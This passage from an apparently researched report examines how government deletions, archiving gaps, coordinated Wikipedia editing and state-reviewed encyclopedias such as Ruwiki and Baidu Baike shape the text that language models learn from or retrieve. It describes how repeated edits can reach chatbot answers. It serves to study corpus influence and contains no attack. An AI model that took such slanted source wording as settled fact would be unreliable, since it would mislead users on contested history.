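Philadelphia sued on the day the panels came down. In February 2026 a judge ordered the Park Service to put everything back, and it had restored part of the exhibit when the Third Circuit appeals court halted the work. The Third Circuit unanimously reversed the order in June (Casey and Lauer, 2026, *Trump administration wins appeal to replace slavery exhibit at Washington's Philadelphia home*). The judges found that the city had no statutory, property or contractual right to "curate the exhibits" (quoted in KYW Newsradio, *Federal appeals court rules Trump administration can replace President's House slavery exhibit*).

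In July a lower court followed this ruling and dismissed four of the city's five claims. By 3 September the Third Circuit had refused to rehear the case. The claim that the Park Service had broken its agreements with the city was still pending, and the city could ask the Supreme Court to review the other four.

Six conservation, history and science groups brought a wider case in Massachusetts. On 12 June Judge Angel Kelley ordered the Park Service to restore everything it had removed under Burgum's order and make no further changes. Kelley (2026) wrote in *National Parks Conservation Association v. United States Department of the Interior* that the government was telling "half-truths" and that the laws governing the parks did not authorise this.

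On 2 July an appeals court put Kelley's order on hold until it ruled on the government's appeal. Raymond (2026) notes in *Trump wins court reprieve from restoring slavery, climate park exhibits* that Democratic presidents appointed all three judges. The groups had to show that they or their members would probably suffer irreparable harm without an immediate order, and the only specific example Kelley relied on was a mother who used park signs to teach her children. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *National Parks Conservation Association v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026) points out that officials had not removed anything from the parks she had definite plans to visit. The judges did not decide whether Burgum's order was lawful.

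The Third Circuit ruled on who may choose the exhibits, and the First Circuit ruled on who would be harmed while the case continued. Neither appeals court endorsed the government's account of the past.

### Russia and Hong Kong

In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners at Katyn and other places, and the Soviet government blamed Nazi Germany until 1990. Russian prosecutors closed their investigation in 2004. A state commission then classified 36 of the 183 volumes of evidence as top secret, and the decision to close the case was secret too.

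Russia refused to give that decision to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that disclosure would harm national security. In *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), the court found that this refusal broke Russia's duty to cooperate with it. Russia's archive service had put scans of the Soviet leadership's 1940 execution order online in 2010, but the prosecutors' reasons for dropping the case remained secret.

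The secret volumes were never on the web, so no crawler could have collected them. Classifying them affects a corpus indirectly, by preventing books, articles and web pages that historians might have written from them.

Hong Kong lost large amounts of published news in 2021. In May the public broadcaster RTHK began deleting programmes more than a year old from YouTube and Facebook, saying this matched the time limit on its own website. In June the pro-democracy newspaper Apple Daily shut down and took its website offline after police arrested executives and the authorities froze its assets. Stand News, an online outlet, did the same in December after a police raid. State pressure on the two publishers took their articles offline without the state having to delete them itself.

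Reuters reported that activists copied Apple Daily articles to ARWeave, a storage network that no single company controls. They had to hurry, whereas American archivists could prepare for a presidential transition months in advance.

### The End of Term Archive

The most systematic American rescue effort is the End of Term Archive, a joint project that copies federal websites before and after each presidential election. The Internet Archive, one of its members, says the project chooses sites from lists of government web addresses and public nominations. The latest round ran from September 2024 to April 2025. The other participants were Common Crawl, the volunteer group ArchiveTeam, Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab, the University of North Texas Libraries and Webrecorder, which makes archiving software.

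*End of Term 2024 Dataset* (Alam and Phillips, 2026) describes an archive that takes up 2.29 petabytes after compression. The main files use the standard WARC format, which stores each page as the server sent it, along with its address and the time of capture. A second set, in WET format, holds only the plain text and takes up 7.27 terabytes, about 0.3% as much space. Anyone may download and use the files without restriction. Common Crawl publishes its own crawls in the same formats, so a developer who can process those needs little new software to add this archive.

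The archive has gaps. A page that an agency published after April 2025 and deletes before the next round will survive only if someone else saves it. Saving a page may also not preserve an interactive tool on it. When the White House removed a map-based tool for finding communities with heavy pollution, environmental groups had to rebuild it and had a working copy online three days later. Archivists also cannot save measurements that a government stops taking. Gretchen Gehrke of the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which tracks changes to federal websites, said that small non-profits "are not going to be sending up a satellite".

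### Why a saved copy may not reach a model

Common Crawl's regular crawls collect what is online at the time. If an agency has deleted a page, the crawler receives an error or an empty page. Common Crawl helped collect the End of Term files, but they are stored separately, so a developer who downloads only recent regular crawls doesn't get them.

For example, take a Justice Department press release that went online in March 2021 and disappeared in May 2026:

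| Text the developer uses | Does it include the press release? |
|---|---|
| All regular crawls since 2021 | Yes, if at least one of them collected it |
| Only crawls from June 2026 onwards | No, unless another site has republished it |
| Crawls from June 2026 onwards and the End of Term 2024 files | Yes, if the End of Term crawlers collected it |

Developers who use many years of crawls, as FineWeb's did, keep much deleted text without trying to, though this doesn't determine which version of a changed page they keep. Some developers want only recent text for sensible reasons, such as keeping up with new laws and events, but they lose the deleted pages.

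A deleted page is more likely to reach these developers' models if it is republished at a new address than if it is stored in an archive, because later crawls can collect the republished copy like any other page. Former staff of Climate.gov, a NOAA website whose address now redirects elsewhere, planned to republish its contents on an independent site. A republished page no longer has a government address, so a developer may not recognise it as an official record. Lawfare deals with this by linking every recovered page to the saved government original, so anyone can check that the two match. This helps only if the developer keeps the link, and plain-text corpora usually omit links.

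## Contested and coordinated editing of Wikipedia

Unlike most websites, Wikipedia keeps nearly every earlier version of an article and shows which account or internet address made each change, so anyone can find out when a sentence about the past appeared or disappeared. It is much harder to find out why someone made the change, because people may make the same edit for different reasons. Someone who plays down a massacre may be following a government's orders, promoting a cause they believe in, or relying on different books from other editors.

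### How an article changes

Anyone can edit most articles or revert an edit, which means restoring the previous version. Editors who disagree are supposed to settle the matter on the article's discussion page. If they keep reverting each other instead, they are in an *edit war*.

Wikipedia's sourcing rules bar editors from adding their own research and require them to support claims with sources that the community considers reliable. According to Miller, Smith and colleagues in *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022), volunteers keep lists of banned sources, which include Russian and Chinese state media and some Western outlets. These lists differ between languages. The Insider's *Wiki Wars* reports that Persian-language Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media. Some people who edit for money get round the rules by paying a low-quality news site to publish a claim, then citing it.

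Administrators are volunteers, usually elected by other editors, who can block an account from editing or lock a page so that most people can't change it. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, points out that a lock stops an edit war but preserves whichever version was there at the time. On some heated subjects, English Wikipedia accepts edits only from people who have already made at least 500. One editor reportedly reached that total by changing "LGBTQ" to "LGBTQ+" in hundreds of articles.

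Some people use several accounts, which Wikipedians call *sock puppets*, to make one opinion look like many. Any editor can present evidence of sock puppets. If an administrator finds it convincing, a trusted user called a CheckUser can compare the accounts' internet addresses. Miller and colleagues counted only 52 CheckUsers.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that owns the site, rarely intervenes in the content of articles. Each language edition largely writes its own rules and chooses its own administrators. This system needs many volunteers, and small editions often have too few. It works best against obvious vandalism, which editors usually remove quickly, though a snapshot taken for a training corpus can include vandalism that they haven't yet removed.

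### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators on Croatian Wikipedia introduced far-right bias and false history, and blocked editors who objected. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) examines how this happened.

One example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp in the Nazi puppet state that ruled Croatia from 1941 to 1945. The Ustasha, the fascist movement that ran the state, massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the much lower death tolls of known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates. A developer who copied the Croatian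 edition at any time in those years would have got this account, whereas ordinary vandalism gets into a copy only if the copy happens to be made before editors remove it.

By 2020, volunteers had removed many of the administrators. The next year, the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment of the edition. It found deep-rooted bias and disinformation throughout, and called the case "project capture", comparing it to interest groups taking over a state's institutions. Administrators had deflected complaints by playing down facts, pointing to other people's faults, and discrediting or bullying their critics.

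These people were partisans, and neither Kharazian and colleagues nor The Insider reports that the Croatian government directed them. In 2013 the education minister even urged pupils and students not to use the site.

The assessment put part of the blame on a decision to create separate national editions for Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian, which are variants of one language. That made each edition more attractive to nationalists. But it can't be the whole explanation, because nobody captured the Serbian or Bosnian edition. Nobody captured the older Serbo-Croatian edition either, which serves speakers of all the variants. Kharazian and colleagues give these figures for the four, with monthly averages since 2016:

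| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Readers' devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

The Bosnian edition probably had too few readers to be worth capturing. The Serbo-Croatian edition also had a small audience, and it attracted people who were tired of nationalist disputes. One editor described it as a place for outcasts.

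The Serbian edition was as attractive a target as the Croatian one, but it was not taken over. Kharazian and colleagues argue that this was because it was more open and had better rules. One of its founders made anyone who stayed for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a "bureaucrat", the rank that can appoint administrators. This gave power to people with different politics. Another editor estimated that the split between liberals and right-wingers was about even.

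Serbian Wikipedia also set out when administrators could block people and how the community could dismiss an administrator. Only people with an established account and some recent edits could vote, which made it harder to rig an election with sock puppets. A local charity, Wikimedia Serbia, added outside scrutiny.

Croatian Wikipedia's founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and the leader of the group that succeeded them was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat. A second leader later filled key posts with friends, including two CheckUsers, one of whom fabricated technical evidence. Administrators could largely do as they liked because the edition had no written blocking policy. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech.

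This explanation is convincing, but it rests on 15 interviews from 2022, when the interviewees already knew the outcome, and only nine of them were Croatian or Serbian editors. Serbian Wikipedia also had far more active editors, which may have protected it regardless of its rules. On the other hand, complaints about Azerbaijani Wikipedia describe a similar combination of abusive blocks, sock puppets and decisions in private chat groups, along with revisionism about the Armenian Genocide.

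Serbian Wikipedia also had some nationalist history. An early version of its article on Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army massacred Bosniaks in 1995, played down the killings. But on Serbian Wikipedia, other editors could contest the article without losing their accounts.

### Blocked editors and the Russo-Ukrainian war

Partisans can also concentrate on one subject in an edition they don't control. Miller and colleagues, working with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, looked for signs of this in the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war. By 1 March 2022, 1,766 users had edited it 7,905 times. Wikipedia had blocked 86 of these users, excluding three malfunctioning bots. It blocked 41 for suspected sock puppetry or similar misuse of accounts, and the rest for breaking other rules, for example by abusing other editors or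 persistently adding unsourced claims.

The researchers first mapped the 332,990 other pages that the 86 accounts had edited, then looked for clusters of pages that the same few accounts had worked on. Three accounts overlapped heavily in a cluster about airports and commercial aviation. They could belong to one person who divided their edits between accounts to avoid notice, a tactic that an administrator had described in a separate investigation, or to three people who are interested in aviation.

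Next, the researchers checked the links in the 681 edits that the blocked users had made to the war article, and judged that 22 edits linked to state-sponsored or state-affiliated sites. They read those 22 and decided that 16, just over 2% of the 681, matched the narratives of Kremlin information warfare. Some of the 16 made pro-Western accounts sound less certain, and others added Kremlin press releases or historical background that favoured Russia.

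Finally, they searched everything the 86 had edited for links to the same kinds of site, and found 2,421 edits on 667 pages. They suggest that this could help find other pages under threat, but the links are weak evidence of propaganda. A list of traffic collisions had the most such edits, with 243, while the article on the 2014 Crimean crisis had 70 and one on a Formula One season had 24. Russian news sites report car crashes too, so someone compiling a list of crashes could cite them for innocent reasons. The researchers' list of state-linked sites was also too broad. It included TheBlaze and WND, two private American conservative outlets, and Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency.

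Miller and colleagues did not attribute the edits to the Russian state. They caution that the patterns they found don't necessarily show coordination or strategic intent, and that ideological, commercial and state-backed editing can look identical. They also didn't compare the blocked users with unblocked ones, so the study doesn't show whether 16 suspicious edits is unusually high.

For *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), Laura Kurek and colleagues interviewed 13 experienced editors of English Wikipedia's articles about the Russia-Ukraine war. The editors said they had seen no clear evidence of a state-backed operation, but that supporters of both Russia and Ukraine had caused them a great deal of work.

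This is good evidence against a large, clumsy campaign on English Wikipedia, but weaker evidence against a patient one, in which a government's agents make useful edits for years and win positions of trust. One person Miller and colleagues interviewed also complained that editors who accuse someone of being a state agent are more likely to face sanctions than the person they accuse. That would discourage people from reporting their suspicions.

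The closest thing to a confirmed case of such infiltration occurred on Chinese-language Wikipedia. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users linked to a group in mainland China and removed the administrator powers of 12 more. It said people had ingratiated themselves with the community to gain access and advance an agenda. Miller and colleagues consider this the clearest sign of a concerted state attempt to change Wikipedia, but the public evidence that the group was organised and held pro-government views is stronger than the evidence that a government directed it.

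Editors can coordinate without government orders. In 2009, 24 users of Russian-language Wikipedia planned edits about the Armenian-Azerbaijani conflict on a private mailing list, until an Armenian joined the list and published the messages. An editor told The Insider that some members had links to Azerbaijan's Academy of Sciences, but those links don't show that the Academy asked them to coordinate.

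Coordination is harder to establish without leaked messages. In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, accused 30 editors of working together against Israel on English Wikipedia. It pointed to their exceptional activity, their votes, and tens of thousands of cases in which several of them edited the same article at about the same time. Such patterns justify a closer look, but people who care strongly about the same war will often edit the same articles on the same days, especially when there is news.

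### Birthplaces in the Soviet-ruled Baltic states

A recent dispute about the Baltic states shows how all three explanations can compete to account for a change of a few words. The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, lost them to Germany during the war, and ruled them again from 1944 until 1991. English Wikipedia used to give the birthplace of someone born there in this period as, for example, "Riga, Latvia". On 26 October 2025, an editor opened a discussion about how the summary box at the top of a biography should give these birthplaces. Nineteen people took part, and the outcome was "Riga, Latvian SSR, Soviet Union", according to Inbox.lv's *A Rinkevics was born in the USSR!* (2026), which relays an investigation by Latvian Radio.

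In December, a user called Gigman changed the listed birthplaces of about 600 Estonians, once editing for more than 21 hours without a long break. The first was Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief and a former Estonian prime minister. Others made similar changes to the biographies of Latvians and Lithuanians, including both countries' presidents. When Baltic users restored the old wording, somebody usually soon reverted their edits and cited the discussion.

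The Estonian journalist Ronald Liive called the changes an attempt to rewrite the country's history. The Wikimedia Foundation defended the changes as a consensus that volunteers had reached over six weeks (Frolova, 2026, *Pro-Russian Narratives Target Wikipedia, Marking a Dangerous Trend for AI Chatbot Data*). EUvsDisinfo describes Estonian history as a target of coordinated action by "Kremlin-aligned actors", but its article gives no evidence linking these editors to the Russian state.

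Latvian Radio's evidence is circumstantial. The person who opened the discussion had said that they grew up in Moscow, but that doesn't show whom they work for. The discussion covered all three countries, so editors who applied its outcome would have made similar changes across all three even without coordinating. Quick reverts are common on pages that many people watch. Editors zealously enforcing the result of a public discussion would explain all of this evidence, though that doesn't rule out state involvement.

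The new wording, "Latvian SSR, Soviet Union", correctly names the administration that governed Riga in 1973, but it leaves out the occupation. Many countries never recognised the Soviet annexation, and the Baltic states hold that they continued to exist in law throughout. "Riga, Latvia" omits Soviet rule, so either wording can mislead somebody who reads only the summary box. A phrase such as "Soviet-occupied Latvia" would state both facts.

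EUvsDisinfo also reports more serious changes, including edits that described Estonia's War of Independence of 1918–1920 as "separatism from Russia". This description changes what a reader would think the war was about, and a longer label could not fix that.

The birthplace edits have already reached chatbots. When Latvian Radio asked ChatGPT where several well-known Latvians were born, it sometimes gave the Soviet wording and cited Wikipedia. The citations suggest that ChatGPT retrieved the wording, in which case its answer could change soon after the article did. A model that had learned the wording from a snapshot of Wikipedia during training would be harder to correct. The edits repeat one formula in hundreds of biographies, which makes it easy for a model to learn.

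### Governments against editors

Prosecutions show state involvement much more directly than edit histories do. On 7 April 2022, a court in Brest, Belarus, sentenced Pavel Pernikau, a human rights defender, to two years in prison for "discrediting the Republic of Belarus". The evidence included edits to three Wikipedia articles, two in Russian and one in Belarusian. According to The Insider, the articles concerned government censorship and the protesters the regime killed in 2020 and 2021. In June, a court in Minsk sentenced Mark Bernstein, a prominent editor of Russian-language Wikipedia, to three years of restricted freedom over articles on the site.

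The sentences probably also led other Belarusians to censor themselves. Editors abroad can add some of the missing material, but they may lack access to witnesses and local documents.

Courts in democracies can also put pressure on editors. The news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued the Wikimedia Foundation in India over a Wikipedia article that reported accusations that ANI had spread government propaganda. ANI is a private company, so the lawsuit was not an act of the state. But when volunteers wrote an article about the case, the Delhi High Court ordered the Foundation to take it down. India's Supreme Court overturned that order in May 2025 after the Foundation appealed.

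The High Court also sought information about the people who had edited the article on ANI. Shlomit Aharoni Lir, a researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, told The Insider that the Foundation had disclosed the editors' details at the court's request. People with a real defamation complaint need a way to pursue it, but the prospect of being identified may deter careful editors from writing about powerful organisations, though the consequences in India are far milder than a Belarusian prison sentence.

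China first blocked Wikipedia in June 2004, on the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and has blocked every language edition since 2019. A state can block Wikipedia more easily when its citizens have another encyclopedia that follows official rules, such as Baidu Baike in China or Ruwiki in Russia.

### Whether editions come to agree

Over time, Wikipedia can also reduce national bias. *Converging “Truths”?* (2025), a working paper from a project by Michael Kummer and Sebastian Steffen, compares how different language editions describe more than 100 old battles. Austria fought Napoleon's army at Aspern-Essling in 1809. Until 2007, German Wikipedia called the battle an Austrian victory and French Wikipedia called it a French one. The French edition now calls it an Austrian victory without strategic consequences. The gap between the two editions' figures for French casualties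 has shrunk from 9,000 to 500.

To measure disagreement across many battles, the researchers first calculate how many more casualties one side had than the other, according to each edition. They then compare the two results. They do the same for the number of troops. For Trafalgar, English sources give 30,000 French and 17,000 British, while French sources give 26,000 and 18,500. The disagreement is therefore

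(30,000 − 17,000) − (26,000 − 18,500) = 5,500

Two editions score zero if they agree on both numbers, but also if their figures for both sides differ by the same amount.

*Converging “Truths”?* examines whether editors corrected their figures after someone linked an article to its counterpart in another language, which puts the rival account one click away. Among articles with figures from before the link, it reports that the average disagreement about casualties fell from over 15,000 to 5,000 within three months and disappeared after a little more than a year. But disagreement about troop numbers grew after linking and began to shrink only after five or six quarters. The text of articles also became more similar across languages.

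The evidence for convergence is less secure than the casualty result suggests. Few articles had usable figures from before the change, and in one part of the analysis only 43 article-language pairs had casualty figures at the start. *Convergence of Truth through Language Links in Historical Data* (Weishaupt, 2025), a master's thesis that Kummer supervised, examined yearly versions of battle articles and found no convergence. Most figures rarely changed, and some disagreements grew. The thesis used less frequent snapshots than the working paper, which might explain part of the difference, but the two results are hard to reconcile completely.

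Errors about old battles should also be relatively easy to correct. No government is likely to prosecute someone for revising Austrian losses in 1809, and few editors would stay up for 21 hours to defend them. Even so, the last big correction to the figures for Aspern-Essling came in 2015, eight years after the French edition stopped describing the battle as a French victory. A corpus built from a snapshot taken between those two changes would contain the old disagreement.

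Agreement between language editions doesn't guarantee accuracy, since editors can copy the same mistake from one language to another. Within a single edition, the account that survives may belong to the more determined side. Morris-O'Connor, Strotmann and Zhao (2022), in *The colonization of Wikipedia*, studied edit wars across English Wikipedia and found that camps that won outright used biased editing tactics much more than the camps they defeated. Their detailed example concerns traditional medicine, and they clearly sympathise with the losing side, so the finding needs a separate test on historical articles. Researchers could check whether the winning versions in edit wars over well-documented events were closer to what historians have established.

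## Encyclopedias written to state rules

Wikipedia mostly leaves disputes about articles to its volunteer editors. At Ruwiki in Russia and Baidu Baike in China, staff make the final decision and have to follow national law. Neither site is a government department, so most of what they leave out reflects the publisher's judgement about what officials will accept.

### How Ruwiki began

A *fork* is a copy of an encyclopedia that people edit separately under different rules. Forking Wikipedia is legal and fairly easy, because its licence lets anyone reuse the text and its software is free. The Bell's *Russia invests in a homemade Wikipedia* counts more than 1,000 clones worldwide, about 150 of them in Russian.

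Vladimir Medeyko used to head the Russian branch of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia. In June 2023 he launched a test version of Ruwiki, with about 1.9 million articles copied from Russian Wikipedia, and in January 2024 Ruwiki launched in full. The name was already a nickname for Russian Wikipedia. *Russian Wiki-fork flails, failing readers and editors* (Victoria, 2025), an opinion piece in Wikipedia's community newspaper, puts the investment in Ruwiki at about 2 billion roubles ($22 million) and links the money to Yury Kovalchuk, a media owner close to Vladimir Putin.

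Only approved editors can change Ruwiki. Medeyko told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) that adapting the articles begins with "deleting everything that raises even the slightest doubt" and later involves lawyers. He also said Wikipedia had problems with reliability and neutrality, but a lawyer checks whether a sentence could break Russian law, and a well-documented sentence can fail that check.

### Comparing 1.9 million pairs of articles

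In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) compared Ruwiki with its source, Russian Wikipedia. They took a list of article titles from June 2023 and looked up each one on both sites.

Wikipedia's software gives every saved version of an article an ID number and stores it with the number of the previous version. Ruwiki had copied these numbers along with the text. The researchers took the latest Ruwiki version of each article and looked for the same pair of numbers in Russian Wikipedia's history. If they found the pair, nobody at Ruwiki had changed the article. If they didn't, they went back to the last Ruwiki version that matched and compared its text with the latest one. This method doesn't mistake Wikipedia's own later edits for changes by Ruwiki.

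Of 1,925,452 articles, 97.33% were unchanged copies and 0.92% were deleted or inaccessible. Ruwiki's editors had changed the other 33,664, or 1.75%. They had changed the text in about 18,500 of these, or 0.96% of all articles, and in the rest only things like references, tags, images or formatting.

These figures cover May to September 2023, so they describe Ruwiki's test version. They exclude any articles that its editors wrote from scratch.

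The editors seem to have worked office hours. They made 53% of their edits on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC (11:00 to 20:00 in Moscow), compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia, and made very few at weekends. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that many were paid, which fits Medeyko's promise before the launch to pay editors. Russian Wikipedia's editors live in more time zones, which may explain part of the difference. The pattern is evidence that editors were paid, but it doesn't show who gave them instructions.

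### What the editors changed

To sort the changes, the researchers had a language model summarise each one in at most 40 words. A program grouped similar summaries, and the model then named the groups and moved summaries that didn't fit. This covered 30,599 of the changed articles:

| Type of change | Share |
|---|---|
| Moving occupied places from Ukraine to Russia | 24.2% |
| Updating templates, references and geographical labels | 18.2% |
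| Updating labels on cultural topics, including age warnings | 11.8% |
| Rewording descriptions of the war | 11.2% |
| Removing a label that tells editors to take care | 10.4% |
| Changing the account of sanctions | 8.2% |
| Adding tags about Russian law on medicines | 5.3% |
| Changing LGBT topics | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

Territory, wording and sanctions together make up about 44%, or roughly 13,000 articles, though the exact shares are uncertain. After the corrections, 92% of the summaries fitted their groups, but the same language model made that judgement.

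The changes themselves are often only a few words long:

| Article | Russian Wikipedia | Ruwiki |
|---|---|---|
| Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta | "Kherson region, Ukraine" | "Kherson region of Russia" |
| Vladimir Samokish, a Russian politician | Under sanctions "due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine" | On the sanctions lists of the EU, the US and others |
| *Navalny*, a film about the opposition leader Alexey Navalny | "Politician" | "Blogger" |
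| *Svoya igra*, a television quiz | Broadcast "on Sundays" | Broadcast "on weekends" |

The new sentence about Samokish is true, but readers no longer learn why the sanctions exist. The edit to the bay's location treats Russia's claim to the region as settled fact. The quiz show edit is ordinary upkeep, so the 1.75% does not measure distortion. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, Ruwiki's editors also removed a section from the article on George Orwell's novel *1984* that described the Ministry of Truth, the fictional department that falsifies historical records.

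Ruwiki's editors concentrated their changes where Russian and Ukrainian claims conflict. They changed 77.5% of the articles connected with both countries. The references they added most often were to websites of the Russian government or of the administrations in occupied territory, and the ones they deleted most often were to Ukrainian government sites. They also removed links to independent Russian news outlets that the state had labelled "foreign agents" or "undesirable". Readers who doubt a claim may then have only official pages to check it against.

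By October 2025, Ruwiki's article on the war in Ukraine opened by calling it "an indirect military confrontation between Russia and the United States and NATO". Meduza's *Grokipedia vs. Ruwiki* (2025) compares this article with its counterpart on Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched that month. Grokipedia's article said that Russia began a full-scale invasion. But Ruwiki's article on Putin mentioned the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant, despite Ruwiki's censorship, while Grokipedia's left it out, even though Grokipedia isn't subject to state rules.

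### Why a small share of articles can matter

Ruwiki changed 1.75% of articles, and Trokhymovych and colleagues found that the original versions drew 14.2% of page views on Russian Wikipedia. The articles whose text Ruwiki changed made up 0.96% of the total but 9.6% of views, so people read the originals about ten times as often as the average article.

The views date from 2022 and 2023, when interest in the war was especially high, so the share may be lower when interest falls. But the subject has stayed popular on Ruwiki itself. Its article on the war was the second most read in the first three months of 2025, after the one on Russia, according to a company press release that bizon.ru reprinted.

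People probably ask chatbots about many of the subjects they look up in encyclopedias. If so, altered text in the most-read articles will affect more answers than its share of the encyclopedia suggests. This matters most when a chatbot relies on one encyclopedia for its facts. A large training corpus contains thousands of other pages about the invasion of Ukraine, so Ruwiki's article is a tiny part of what a model learns about it.

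But for obscure places, as for the individual Capitol defendants, a small change could have a large effect. Ruwiki's editors added 621 articles to a category called "Villages of the Donetsk People's Republic", using Russia's name for the occupied Ukrainian region of Donetsk. Perhaps few other pages describe these villages.

### Ruwiki and language models

Trokhymovych and colleagues cite a June 2023 interview in which Medeyko announced a plan to train language models on Ruwiki. There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has done so. Medeyko's team has instead connected Ruwiki to an already trained model.

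Since October 2024, Ruwiki's search page has used YandexGPT, a model from the Russian technology company Yandex, to write answers based on Ruwiki's articles, with links to them. This is retrieval, so it doesn't show that Yandex trained the model on Ruwiki.

Journalists who tested the system for Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025) found its answers vague and sometimes contradictory. Connecting the model to censored articles had made it more likely to discuss sensitive subjects. It answered when asked what people could criticise Putin for, which it had refused to do a year earlier. It also explained how to get round Russia's website blocks, with a warning that this might be illegal. Ruwiki's editors had apparently not removed that information from all of their two million articles.

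Medeyko was still discussing work with Yandex in an August 2026 interview with Коммерсантъ, which put Ruwiki's audience at 13 million. The next month Yandex released an experimental model that it had trained from scratch, under a licence that lets anyone use it, as Открытые системы (2026) reported. Outsiders can therefore test it for Ruwiki's wording, such as by asking which country Zburevsky Kut is in. One answer wouldn't prove much, because many Russian websites put the bay in Russia. It would be better evidence if the model reproduced several odd phrases that appear only on Ruwiki.

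Russian developers now have a stronger reason to use text like Ruwiki's. A law that took effect on 1 September 2026 offers state support to developers of large models if their models conform to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", according to *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026). Training on articles that lawyers have already checked is a convenient way to reduce the risk that a model gives a forbidden answer.

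ФедералПресс's *Фабрика фейков* ("Fake factory", 2026) reports complaints by Russian researchers and historians that Wikipedia falsifies Russian history and so harms AI training, along with calls for "sovereign" sources of knowledge. Wikipedia does contain distortions, as the Croatian edition showed, and a carefully edited rival could correct some of them, but only if its editors were free to write "invasion" when the evidence supports the word.

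### Baidu Baike

Baidu Baike reviews edits before publishing them, while edits to Chinese-language Wikipedia appear immediately. The effect of this review depends on the rules that reviewers apply and on what happens to people who submit forbidden material. Review is not censorship in itself, since any publisher may check facts before printing them.

Yang and Roberts describe Baidu Baike's rules for editors. Editors must register their real names, so anyone who writes about a banned subject can expect the authorities to find them. On pages about national leaders, other political figures and the military, editors may cite only government media, such as the news agency Xinhua and the party newspaper *People's Daily*. An editor cannot cite a historian's book that contradicts *People's Daily* on those pages.

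Some subjects have no page. In 2021 Baidu Baike had no entry for the "June 4th Incident", the usual Chinese name for the Tiananmen Square massacre. It also lacked entries for the Democracy Wall, where people in Beijing put up posters calling for political reform in the late 1970s, and for well-known activists such as Chen Guangcheng and Wu'erkaixi. Chinese-language Wikipedia covered all of these. When the researchers tried to create an entry for Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error.

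Without an internal list of banned topics, outsiders can't tell how many of an encyclopedia's gaps result from state orders. A page may be missing simply because no one has written it. An error message when someone tries to create the page is much better evidence of a state order than the page's absence.

Developers could find and remove a false article about the massacre, but Baidu Baike has no article on it, so they have to get the facts from somewhere else. Leaving out Baidu Baike would not be enough to avoid official wording, which also reaches Chinese training text through news that follows state scripts.

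### How a block weakens an encyclopedia

China's blocks left Chinese-language Wikipedia with fewer readers and writers. A *virtual private network* (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, can get around the blocks, but Yang and Roberts cite evidence that very few people in mainland China use one to do so. Most readers used Baidu Baike instead, so writers had more reason to contribute there.

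Developers can then prefer the state-reviewed source for technical reasons alone. Baidu Baike was much larger than Chinese-language Wikipedia, and word vectors trained on it did better on some language tasks. A researcher could sensibly choose it for those reasons without being ordered to avoid Wikipedia.

Developers outside China can still download all of Chinese-language Wikipedia, and on some subjects it remains the better source despite its size. The researchers searched for links to 18 people whom the Chinese Communist Party denounces, and Wikipedia had more pages linking to 12 of them. But it lacks whatever mainland historians and witnesses would have written if China had not blocked the site.

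Russia could try the same approach. Cyprus Mail (2024) reported that when Ruwiki fully launched in January 2024, officials said they had no plans to block Wikipedia yet, though courts had fined it over articles about Ukraine. Advertising alone has not won Ruwiki many of Wikipedia's readers. In one month of 2025, people searched Yandex for "Wikipedia" 5.5 million times and for "RuWiki" about 35,000 times, though these figures exclude people who go straight to either site.

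On 28 August 2026, hundreds of people in Russia complained that Wikipedia would not open. The Moscow Times relayed reports that it worked only through a VPN (*«Заблокирована». «Википедия» перестала открываться в России без VPN*, 2026). In *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as “Undesirable?”*, published on 1 December, Kolomychenko (2026) argues that the Kremlin has failed to control Wikipedia or build a viable replacement, and is running out of options.

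Hiring a rival encyclopedia's writers can also weaken it, especially in a small language. Ruwiki also copied the Bashkir and Tatar editions of Wikipedia, which are in two of Russia's minority languages. Victoria reports that Bashkir Wikipedia lost 29% of its active editors. Tatar Wikipedia had only a modest decline. Victoria quotes an anonymous source who blames the Bashkir loss on Ruwiki recruiting several of the most productive editors with paid work. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one source in a newspaper for Ruwiki's competitors.

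### Comparing the encyclopedias with word vectors

Yang and Roberts tested whether a program learns different associations from the two Chinese encyclopedias. They used word vectors, a method older than today's large language models. A *word vector* is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program calculates it from the words that tend to appear near that word. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists, so "purse" is closer to "handbag" than to "airplane".

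Other researchers had already made one set of vectors from Baidu Baike and another from Chinese-language Wikipedia, using the same program and 300 numbers per word. Yang and Roberts compared the two sets in four steps:

1. They chose words to test in ten categories, including democracy, surveillance and historical events such as the Cultural Revolution. For most categories, Chinese speakers picked a central word, collected the 50 closest words from each encyclopedia, and removed any that didn't belong.
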